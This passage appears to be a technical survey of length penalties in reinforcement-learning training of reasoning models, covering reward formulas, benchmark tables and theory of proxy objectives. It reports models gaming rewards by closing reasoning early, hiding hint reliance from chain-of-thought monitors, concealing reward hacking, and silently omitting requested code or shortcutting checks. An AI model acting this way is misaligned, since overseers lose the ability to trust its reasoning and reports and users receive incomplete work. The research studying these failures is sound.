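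The main weakness of this evidence is that the baseline is the model from before training. Reinforcement learning without a length limit might have raised accuracy much further. The method also did less well on a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 6,000 tokens. The model's average length fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but its AIME accuracy also dropped, from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues suspect that public training problems were too easy for this model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and averaged 3,237 tokens.

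*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) makes the limit more flexible by giving the model several problems at once with a shared budget, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems. The reward does not penalize length within the budget, but a long solution to the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the others.

### Multiplying by a length factor

Li and colleagues call their method Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

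$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L / \bar{L}},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the group's average length. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

Their argument against additive terms compares the advantages before division by the standard deviation. If $S$ is a score that rises as outputs get shorter, and $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group averages, these are

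$$\text{additive: } (R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S),$$

$$\text{multiplicative: } R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \text{Cov}(R, S).$$

An additive length term has weight λ even when an output gets no task reward, whereas a multiplicative one is weighted by the task reward $R$, so length matters more for good outputs than for bad ones. In the experiments, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every λ tested. A training run that used the penalty from Kimi k1.5, which also applies to long wrong answers, collapsed.

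Li and colleagues show that when rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying the reward by a length term is equivalent to gating, which applies the length penalty only to correct answers. The two methods differ with a reward model, whose score can take any value in between, because gating then needs a threshold for a good answer. Every threshold they tried produced overly short outputs and lower rewards than plain GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with multiplication scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers of 1,178 tokens, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens for plain GRPO.

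Even with multiplication, when every answer in a group is correct, the longest one always gets a negative advantage because its reward is below the group's average. Li and colleagues discard these groups and then choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never has a negative advantage.

This table compares what happens in groups where correctness doesn't vary, assuming that the trainer normalizes within groups and keeps all of them.

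| Reward | All answers wrong | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Additive penalty per token | Pushes towards shorter answers | Pushes towards shorter answers |
| L1 with an exact target | Pushes towards the target | Pushes towards the target |
| Arora and Zanette | No push | Pushes towards shorter answers |
| Truncation | No push | No push if all fit within the limit |
| GR³ | No push | Pushes towards shorter answers |

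Li and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter models that all started from the same DeepSeek model. These are some of their results, again with average tokens in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% (13,213) | 39.4% (14,032) | 92.1% (3,994) |
| DLER | 49.5% (3,272) | 35.6% (3,288) | 93.2% (1,650) |
| GRPO, no length term | 57.1% (11,079) | 44.7% (12,540) | 92.1% (5,006) |
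| GR³ | 60.1% (7,923) | 46.9% (8,582) | 94.0% (1,764) |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because Li and colleagues trained both models. GR³ used 28% fewer tokens than GRPO on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. The table suggests that DLER's limit lowers accuracy on hard problems, but it doesn't show that multiplying the reward by a length term works better than truncating outputs, because DLER is a released model with a much tighter limit. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR³ scored 41.6 and GRPO 42.4, so shorter outputs may have slightly lowered the score there.

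Multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor does not guarantee that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one. In *HMPO* (2026), the factor is zero for correct answers over an adaptive budget, so they earn the same as wrong answers. The outcome also depends on which tokens the penalty counts. In early runs for *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), the penalty covered only the reasoning before the final answer, and the model learned to avoid it by closing the reasoning block early. Penalizing the total length removed this exploit.

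### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Comparisons between released models can't separate the effect of length from differences in data, training time and optimizer. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota therefore trained many models that differed only in how training controlled length (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). They used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. For each model and subject, they kept the data, the number of steps and the cap of about 16,000 tokens the same across runs.

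The DeepSeek model went through the widest range of methods: averaging the loss within each output or over all tokens, both without a penalty; Arora and Zanette's reward; a method called DRPO, which gives short correct answers more weight; and an adaptive penalty called ALP. The ALP reward is

$$R = c - \beta L \max\!\left(a, \frac{1}{G}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The penalty is strongest on easy problems. For the two Qwen models, Nohara and colleagues compared token averaging without a penalty and ALP at several strengths.

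In most cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best ALP run reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. The DeepSeek model showed this pattern with all three kinds of length control and on all four mathematics tests, and also on programming tests.

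Some results did not fit this pattern. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP run. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is so hard that even their longest outputs were shorter than the best length. Chance could also account for some of the differences, since the 5.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is fewer than two problems and each setting was trained only once. The repetition of the pattern across methods and tests is stronger evidence than any one gap.

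#### The most frequent answer keeps improving

Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 answers per problem and checked whether the most frequent one was correct. The share of problems where it was correct kept rising with output length, even where average accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. A model with short outputs solves problem A in 90% of its samples and problem B in 10%, and 60% of its samples for B give the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 50%, and its most common answer is right only for A. A model with long outputs solves A in 60% of its samples and B in 35%, and its other samples are scattered over many wrong answers. Its average accuracy is lower, at 47.5%, but its most common answer is right for both problems.

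The share of samples that differ from the mode measures this scatter. For Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500, the share rose steadily with length, while for the two smaller models it was high for both very short and very long outputs. Very short outputs scattered because the model had not converged on an answer, while very long ones scattered around a most common answer that was more often right.

Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations for the peak with the DeepSeek model. Giving every run the same computing time instead of the same number of steps didn't remove it, so the shortest outputs didn't do badly just because those runs had processed less text. Doubling the test's limit to 64,000 tokens didn't remove it either, but most outputs that exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. Some may have been stuck in loops, which a higher limit can't fix. Reporting the scatter among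 finished outputs alone would show how much of the decline comes from unfinished ones.

The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who reads a single answer would do best near the peak, while someone who takes a majority vote over many samples may gain from longer reasoning. But shorter outputs also leave time for more samples. Liu, Dong and colleagues generated 256 answers per AIME problem in 85 seconds with their shortened model, and at least one was right for 83.3% of the problems. The original model reached the same figure with 16 answers, which took 221 seconds. The shortened model's speed only helps someone who can recognize the right answer among the 256.

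Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so a designer has to search for it. *LACONIC* (2026) replaces the fixed strength with one that adjusts during training to hold the average length near a chosen budget. In tests with budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average stayed close to the budget, but the designer still has to know which budget is best.

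### Length terms in production training

Developers of released models now report using length terms, often together with other measures and with adjustments during training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA reports that the model's reasoning quickly grew longer during training on human preferences, even though the reward model judged only the final answer. NVIDIA added a bonus for outputs that were short relative to their group, weighted separately for the reasoning and the answer. The bonuses and penalties in each group summed to zero, and an extra bonus went only to outputs that were both concise and good. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

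A year later, NVIDIA began varying the strength of the penalty. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small conversational model, it raised similar penalties when outputs grew too long. It then found that tightening and loosening them in cycles improved accuracy while keeping outputs short. The report gives no figures for a matched run with constant penalties, so this finding rests more on practical experience than on measurement.

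One run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reversed Arora and Zanette's gate by penalizing long failures. An output whose reward was no higher than its group's average began to lose reward after 32,768 tokens, up to 0.25. Better outputs had no length penalty until late in the run, when NVIDIA added a small length term for the whole group. This design protects long successes, but it rewards giving up earlier on problems the model can't solve.

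JetBrains took a less direct approach in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). For the version of its model that answers without separate reasoning, it scaled down the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures imply that answers shrank from roughly 10,000 characters to 3,000, although the penalty was based on hesitation words rather than length.

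*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) also bases its penalty on more than the total token count. It divides the reasoning into chunks and sets the penalty according to what each chunk does.

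## Side effects on reasoning, effort and refusals

After training a model with a length penalty, developers usually check its average output length and accuracy. Both can look good even if the model has changed in ways they don't measure. Safety researchers worry most about the chain of thought, which people read, or have another model read, to learn why a model gave an answer and whether it cheated. A length penalty penalizes every sentence of that reasoning, including the sentences a reader needs to judge the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) lists length penalties as one reason why chains of thought may become less useful for monitoring over time.

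### The hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers create cases where they know part of it. In the hint test, they ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

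Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the hint was information the model had received without authorization, a Claude model disclosed it in its reasoning 41% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 19% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. But faithfulness was also lower on harder questions, which usually lead to longer reasoning. Difficulty could therefore account for the pattern, and the result doesn't settle what a length penalty would do.

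*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave hints out because sentences in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may bring no benefit. A length penalty should remove sentences that bring no benefit. However, the length-penalty experiments below trained models on mathematics problems without hints, so the penalty never acted on a sentence about a hint. Any effect on the hint test had to carry over from brevity in mathematics.

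### Mentioning the hint and relying on it

Arora and Zanette gave their 7-billion-parameter models about 5,000 prompts from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, with the professor hint. They counted reasoning as faithful if it contained the word "Stanford" or "Professor". The starting model scored 62.2%. After training with their length penalty, the score was 58.3% at α = 0.05, 48.0% at 0.1, 51.8% at 0.2 and 51.5% at 0.4. Penalties of 0.2 and 0.4 shortened the reasoning more than 0.1 did but didn't lower the score further, so faithfulness doesn't simply decline as reasoning gets shorter.

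In early 2026, two researchers repeated the test on the same models and on two others, Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B, which they trained with the same reward formula. They reached the opposite conclusion. The more training had shortened a model's reasoning on mathematics, the more faithful its reasoning was on the hint test, and the relationship was roughly linear.

The two researchers traced the conflict to the definition of faithfulness. They used a language model as a judge and counted reasoning as faithful only if it used the hint as grounds for the answer. Suppose a model mentions the professor in its chain of thought, writes that it will work independently, and then gives the professor's answer. Arora and Zanette would count that reasoning as faithful, but the two researchers would not. When they counted mentions instead, they reproduced the earlier scores within the margin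 of error for all but one model. Under the stricter definition, faithfulness in the same models rose as the penalty got stronger.

Mentions of the hint can fall while open reliance on it rises, if fewer chains of thought mention the hint and then disown it. Suppose that, out of 100 switched answers, the starting model mentions the hint in 62 and openly relies on it in 20, while the trained model mentions it in 50 and openly relies on it in 30. The count of open reliance is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because a chain of thought that disowns the hint misdescribes how the model got its answer. But any mention is useful to someone who only wants a warning that the prompt contained a hint, so for that purpose the decline in mentions is a loss.

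The rates also depended heavily on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The two researchers had to try several positions before they reproduced the earlier scores, so a single percentage from this test is weak evidence of a model's faithfulness in general.

As a second check, the researchers showed each model the reasoning behind a switched answer and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They phrased the question both positively and negatively to cancel out any tendency to answer yes or no. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the starting model to report having used it. This was true even when both models read the same reasoning from the starting model.

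### The resampling test

Perhaps short chains of thought were already more faithful, and training just made them more common. To test this, the two researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length and measured the starting model's faithfulness rate $f_{\text{before}}$ in each length bucket $b$. They then weighted those rates by the share of the trained model's answers in each bucket:

$$F = \sum_b p_{\text{after}}(b)\, f_{\text{before}}(b).$$

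$F$ is the faithfulness rate the trained model would have if it drew its answers from the starting model and only changed how often each length occurred.

In a made-up example, the starting model is faithful in 40% of its short answers and 20% of its long ones. A quarter of its answers are short, so its overall rate is 25%. Training raises the share of short answers to three quarters, which gives $F = 35\%$. If the trained model's actual rate is 50%, the shift in lengths accounts for 10 of the 25 points gained and leaves 15, or 60%, unexplained. In the real experiment, the most heavily penalized model had about 59% of its rise unexplained.

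The reward here depended on correctness as well as length, because a wrong answer earned nothing. Training could therefore favor any style of reasoning that more often led to correct answers. This result need not contradict the earlier prediction that a length-only reward leaves the content at a given length unchanged.

The test also pools all questions, so a 300-token answer might come from an easy question before training and a hard one afterwards. If hard questions lower faithfulness, as Anthropic found, this pooling would hide part of the rise rather than create it. But training can also change on which questions the model switches, which could bias the result in either direction. A cleaner test would draw many answers to each question from the starting model and match them by length within each question.

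The two researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. They did notice that one model's answers to the professor hint were more faithful at a given length when they used "wait" more often per token. They speculate that the model sometimes alternates between its own answer and the hinted one until it mentions the hint to choose between them.

Faithfulness peaked in the same range of output lengths in every version of Qwen3-4B, so a stronger length penalty might lower it by making outputs shorter than that range. The researchers couldn't check this because they struggled to cut outputs below about 15% of their original length without damaging the model's abilities.

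### Three methods on three models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition problems with three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off outputs at a fixed cap and rewards correct answers. L1 puts a requested length in the prompt. The third method, from Kimi k1.5, compares the lengths of outputs in a group, gives a bonus to shorter correct answers and penalizes longer answers, whether right or wrong.

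They measured faithfulness by prediction instead of hints. Other models saw a question, the trained model's answer and, in half of the comparison, its chain of thought. They then predicted the trained model's answer to a similar question. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without the chain of thought and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning supplied. For the original Olmo model, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 77.9%, so the score is 13.7 / 35.8, or 38.4%.

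The table gives this score for every setting, with the model's consistency in brackets. Consistency is the percentage of ten repeated answers to a question that match the most common answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Group length term | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
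| L1, 512 tokens requested | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens requested | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens requested | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings. However, changes in the faithfulness score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). An explanation can't make a model fully predictable if the model gives different answers to the same question.

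The clearest case is predicting diabetes from a patient's description. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training, when 1,000 tokens were requested, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. It still cited glucose as the main factor, but its score fell from 76.7 to 11.8.

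It is less certain that the length pressure caused the inconsistency, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each trained model with its starting model, not with a copy trained on the same problems for correct answers alone. Reinforcement learning on a small set of mathematics problems might make a model less consistent at medical predictions whether or not the reward depends on length. The differences between methods suggest that the form of the reward matters, but a correctness-only run is needed to measure how much.

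#### What a monitor can detect

The experiments also tested monitorability, which is whether another model can detect from the chain of thought that something in the prompt changed the answer. This is similar to the hint test. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the monitor misses an influence or raises a false alarm.

When the prompt revealed the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The medical prompts included a misleading remark about which answer most colleagues or doctors favored. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on these questions, but L1 with a requested length of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

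The heavily shortened reasoning hid the remark's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often left the remark out of its reasoning, and the monitor classified the remark as ignored in 40% of cases where the model gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often presented the remark as confirmation of a medical argument, in 37% of cases, up from 11%. A search for the word "colleagues" would miss this second change, for the same reason that a search for "Professor" can't detect reliance on a hint.

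Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), whose models exploited a word count by reasoning in Chinese, found no consistent effect. The new comparison fits both results, because the damage was small in most settings and substantial under the tightest budget. It also agrees with the two researchers' replication, which found that a much shorter chain of thought can still reveal what influenced an answer.

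The amount of shortening doesn't explain everything, since the replication cut reasoning on mathematics by about 85% and found more open reliance on hints. The type of pressure may matter. A request for 512 tokens applies to every question, however complicated, while a reward that compares correct answers to the same problem lets the model reason longer when a problem needs it.

### Penalizing what the reasoning says

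A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for a sentence that discloses a shortcut as for any other sentence of equal length, but a penalty on the content of the reasoning can penalize disclosure itself. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to the written reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Either way, the reasoning alone would show an improvement. In an earlier experiment, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately penalized reasoning that revealed reward hacking. A little of this training improved the models, but with too much, they kept hacking and their reasoning no longer revealed their intent.

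A length penalty gives a model much less incentive to leave out a mention of a hint than a content penalty does. Suppose the lengths of correct answers to a problem have a standard deviation of 500 tokens. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.2, leaving out a 15-token sentence about a hint raises the reward of an answer near the average length by $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 15/500 = 0.0015$. If a content penalty subtracted 0.5 for any mention of a shortcut, leaving out the same sentence would raise the reward by more than 300 times as much.

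JetBrains' penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm", described in the previous section, falls between the two kinds. It targets a style of writing rather than disclosure, but if the link between "wait" and faithfulness holds up, it could suppress the kind of reasoning in which models tend to mention hints.

### Shortcuts and missing work

A model can also save tokens by doing less of the task. The two researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The starting model answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts, usually after going through the text word by word. After 100 steps of training at α = 0.4, it answered correctly in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, the model went through the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors.

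The ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely, but possible, that chance explains it. The comparison also lacks a model trained without the penalty. The model used the quicker method from the start of its reasoning, which is more informative than the percentage because it supports the earlier argument that length training can change early choices as well as the stop probability at the end. When asked to work step by step, the trained model used the word-by-word method again.

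A second task asked the model to move one method out of a Python class into a separate function and return the complete code. The most heavily penalized model usually wrote the new function correctly, then copied the class only up to where the old method had been. On two tasks, this left out many of the later methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, performance recovered fully.

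The paper describes this omission as a mild form of laziness that respects the essence of the task. That seems generous, because the prompt asked for the full, working code, and a user who replaced the old file with the output would lose the missing methods. A judge model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect the omission, so a monitor would have to compare the output with the request.

A length penalty can also reduce effort on subjects outside the training data. Arora and Zanette trained models on mathematics and also tested them on logic puzzles, with three seeds per setting. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% of the puzzles after training without a penalty and 24.1% at α = 0.4, while its outputs shrank from 6,212 tokens to 1,326. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell less, from 84.0% to 74.9%, so testing it only on mathematics would have underestimated the damage. The puzzle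 scores varied a lot between seeds, however, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost only 4.5 points on the puzzles. On common-sense questions, which need less reasoning, the smaller model lost about two points and the larger about one.

### Refusals and ordinary conversation

A model can also shorten its output by refusing a request. The two researchers gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception and sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusals with an explanation and curt refusals. Curt refusals were more common after training with a penalty at α = 0.4 than after training without one, by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the DeepSeek model and 3 for Nemotron. Explained refusals were less common. The rates of both kinds of compliance changed little, and the direction varied by model.

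The penalty therefore seems to have changed how the models refused much more than whether they refused. A safety test that records only compliance would show almost no effect, but a user with a legitimate question would lose the explanation that could help them rephrase.

A judge that saw only the final answers in 100 ordinary conversations found no clear difference between Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty in invented facts, confusion, tone or amount of information. Percentages from a sample this small have standard errors of up to 5 points, so the comparison could easily have missed changes as large as those in refusals. All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably complete the long agent tasks they had hoped to use to test monitoring.

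## What a length reward can and cannot show about proxy objectives

Training with a length reward improved answers in some experiments, made them worse in others, and left one model writing random digits. The effect depends largely on how quality varies with length among the outputs that training can reach. Quality and length can be unrelated, conflict, or rise together up to a point.

### Indifference, opposition and correlation

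Suppose a model answers questions in 100, 200 or 300 tokens, equally often, and is right 60% of the time at each length. Training with a target of 200 tokens makes that length more common but leaves accuracy at 60%, which is a case of indifference. Once every answer has 200 tokens, stronger optimization has no further effect because all the rewards are equal. A model that always wrote 200 tokens and was never right would get the same reward, so if accuracy fell for some other reason, the reward wouldn't restore it. A KL penalty partly protects accuracy because it favors the reference model's mix of content at each length.

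A length reward conflicts with answer quality when the target is too short for the content. Suppose a good answer needs three facts, each of which takes 40 tokens to state, and the target is 40 tokens. With absolute deviation as the penalty, an answer with all three facts earns −80, one with two facts earns −40, and one with a single fact earns 0, so the model can raise its reward only by dropping facts. Stronger optimization removes more facts, but the pressure to shorten stops at the target, whereas a reward of $-L$ would favor shorter answers until the answer was empty. Real answers often contain filler that a model can cut first, so a shorter target may do no harm until the filler is gone.

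For correlation, suppose quality on a ten-point scale is $10 - \left(\frac{L-300}{100}\right)^2$.

| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

If the untrained model writes answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens equally often, length and quality correlate at 0.98, so raw length looks like an excellent proxy for quality. Training the model to maximize length improves the answers until they reach 300 tokens and then makes them worse. A target of 300 tokens would avoid the decline, but the designer would have to know that 300 is the best length.

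El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish cases where optimizing a measure too far is useless for the true goal from cases where it is harmful. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that use a proxy to choose among several sampled outputs. They list four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When raw length is the proxy in the correlation example, the true reward rises and then falls. Under opposition, it falls from the start. Under indifference, it stays flat, which isn't on their list.

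The relation between a proxy and the true reward can also change during a training run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this with geometry, representing every policy as a point inside a many-sided solid and every reward as a direction. If the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart, optimizing the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A model that has no filler left to cut is in a similar position, because it can shorten its output further only by dropping content.

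### What a hackable pair establishes

Length and quality form a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because they rank some policies in opposite order. For example, with a target of 100 tokens, a policy that always writes 100 tokens of nonsense gets a reward of 0. A policy that writes good answers, 99% of them 100 tokens long and the rest 101, gets −0.01 on average. The nonsense policy therefore ranks higher on the length reward, even though it would rank lower on any sensible measure of quality.

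Both policies almost perfectly match the target, so ignoring policies with poor length control wouldn't remove the conflict. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, unless two rewards are equivalent or one is constant, they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, no matter how close both policies' proxy scores must be to the best one.

The conflict can disappear when there are only a few policies to choose from. Suppose three saved versions of a model have average length rewards of −40, −10 and −10 and quality scores of 5, 7 and 8. Choosing by length reward can then favor a worse version over a better one only by breaking the tie between the last two. Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind exists for any finite set of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem. The policies' visit counts, which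 record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or tie them. Gradient training moves through a continuous range of policies, however, so the more pessimistic result applies to it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't tell us whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Nearly all of their pairs of true and proxy rewards would count as hackable, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments. That figure doesn't carry over to language models, whose rewards and behavior aren't random, but it shows that hackability can be much more common than an actual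 fall in the true reward.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer one reason why length training often doesn't end in gibberish. They prove, for a simplified policy with exact gradients and a single prompt, that wrongly rewarding some outputs has little effect on training if the initial policy almost never produces them. So if gibberish is rare enough at the start, the usual length reward trains nearly the same model as a version of the reward that gives gibberish the lowest possible score. But the longer training lasts, the rarer gibberish has to be at the start, and the required probability shrinks exponentially. Unusual outputs can become more common during training, as they did in Mukherjee's run.

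### When omitted qualities get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a well-known theoretical argument that whatever an objective leaves out will eventually suffer. It models a world with several attributes that a person values, all limited by a shared resource, and a reward that includes only some of them. In its example, a website's designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Suppose the site starts with 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the optimizer moves everything to those two and ends with about 7.1 of each. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

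The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum is by contradiction. If optimization ended with some diversity left, the optimizer could give up a little of it and use the freed resource to raise revenue, so the end point would not have been the best one.

That step fails when the target length is reachable. Here the reward measures closeness to the target and omits accuracy. If the target is 500 tokens, an accurate answer of exactly that length is already as close as possible, so making it less accurate cannot raise the reward. The table compares this case with a target that is too short for the content.

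| Condition in the model | Reachable target | Target too short for the content |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits something the designer values | Yes, if the designer cares about content | Yes, if the designer cares about content |
| More of the rewarded attribute always earns more | Only up to the target | Only up to the target |
| Giving up omitted quality makes room for more of the rewarded attribute | No | Yes, until the output reaches the target |
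| Omitted quality can fall a long way | Yes | Yes |
| Optimization continues to the best possible reward | Only approximately | Only approximately |

If the target is too short, the argument implies that the output will lose some facts but not all of them, because the pressure to shorten the output ends at 40 tokens. A reward of $-L$ fits the model better because it has no such target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person's total utility can become arbitrarily low. The proof requires that any large enough change be either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the reward regularly. A KL penalty resembles the first remedy, although it limits change in the whole distribution of text rather than in particular qualities. Checking summaries during a run and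 revising the target would be a simple form of the second.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conclude more broadly that reward hacking is structural and not a bug that developers can fix. They assume that a model divides limited effort among several kinds of quality and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They then prove that the unevaluated kinds get less effort than the designer would choose.

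The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal division of effort, not with the untrained model, so a model could improve in every respect during training and still satisfy it. It is also unclear whether hitting a target length takes effort away from accuracy, because the model does about the same computation for a true token as for a false one. Under a tight token limit, however, a token used for one fact isn't available for another. Both theories therefore fit cases where the proxy conflicts with the true objective much better than cases where the two are unrelated.

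### Learned scores and exact counts

The standard experiment on proxy failure in language models used a learned reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs to serve as proxies. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

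For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The formula implies that the gold score is back at its starting level when $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, or when the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was slower, and more training data also helped.

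Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two causes of the decline. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may extend that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. Alternatively, informative answers may be both longer and better, so extra length doesn't help unless it adds information. They had also seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

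A token count lacks the main weakness of learned rewards, which can be wrong about the property they are supposed to measure, often on unusual outputs that nobody has examined. Optimization makes those outputs more common. A token count is always accurate, and it is known from the start to ignore quality entirely. So the 500-token and 100-token runs reproduce the rising proxy score in this experiment, but their reward has no unknown errors for optimization to exploit.

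Errors in a learned reward can also be large enough to make a KL penalty ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when extreme errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, without being any more useful than the base model. The reward models they tested had errors consistent with extreme errors being rare enough to avoid this failure, but they warn that future rewards may differ. A target-length reward can't fail this way because its maximum is zero.

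### How far a correlation carries

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes the correlation case more precise. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and quality in the untrained model's outputs, and let $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ be the changes in average proxy and average quality after training. For a model whose reward depends on the whole output,

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

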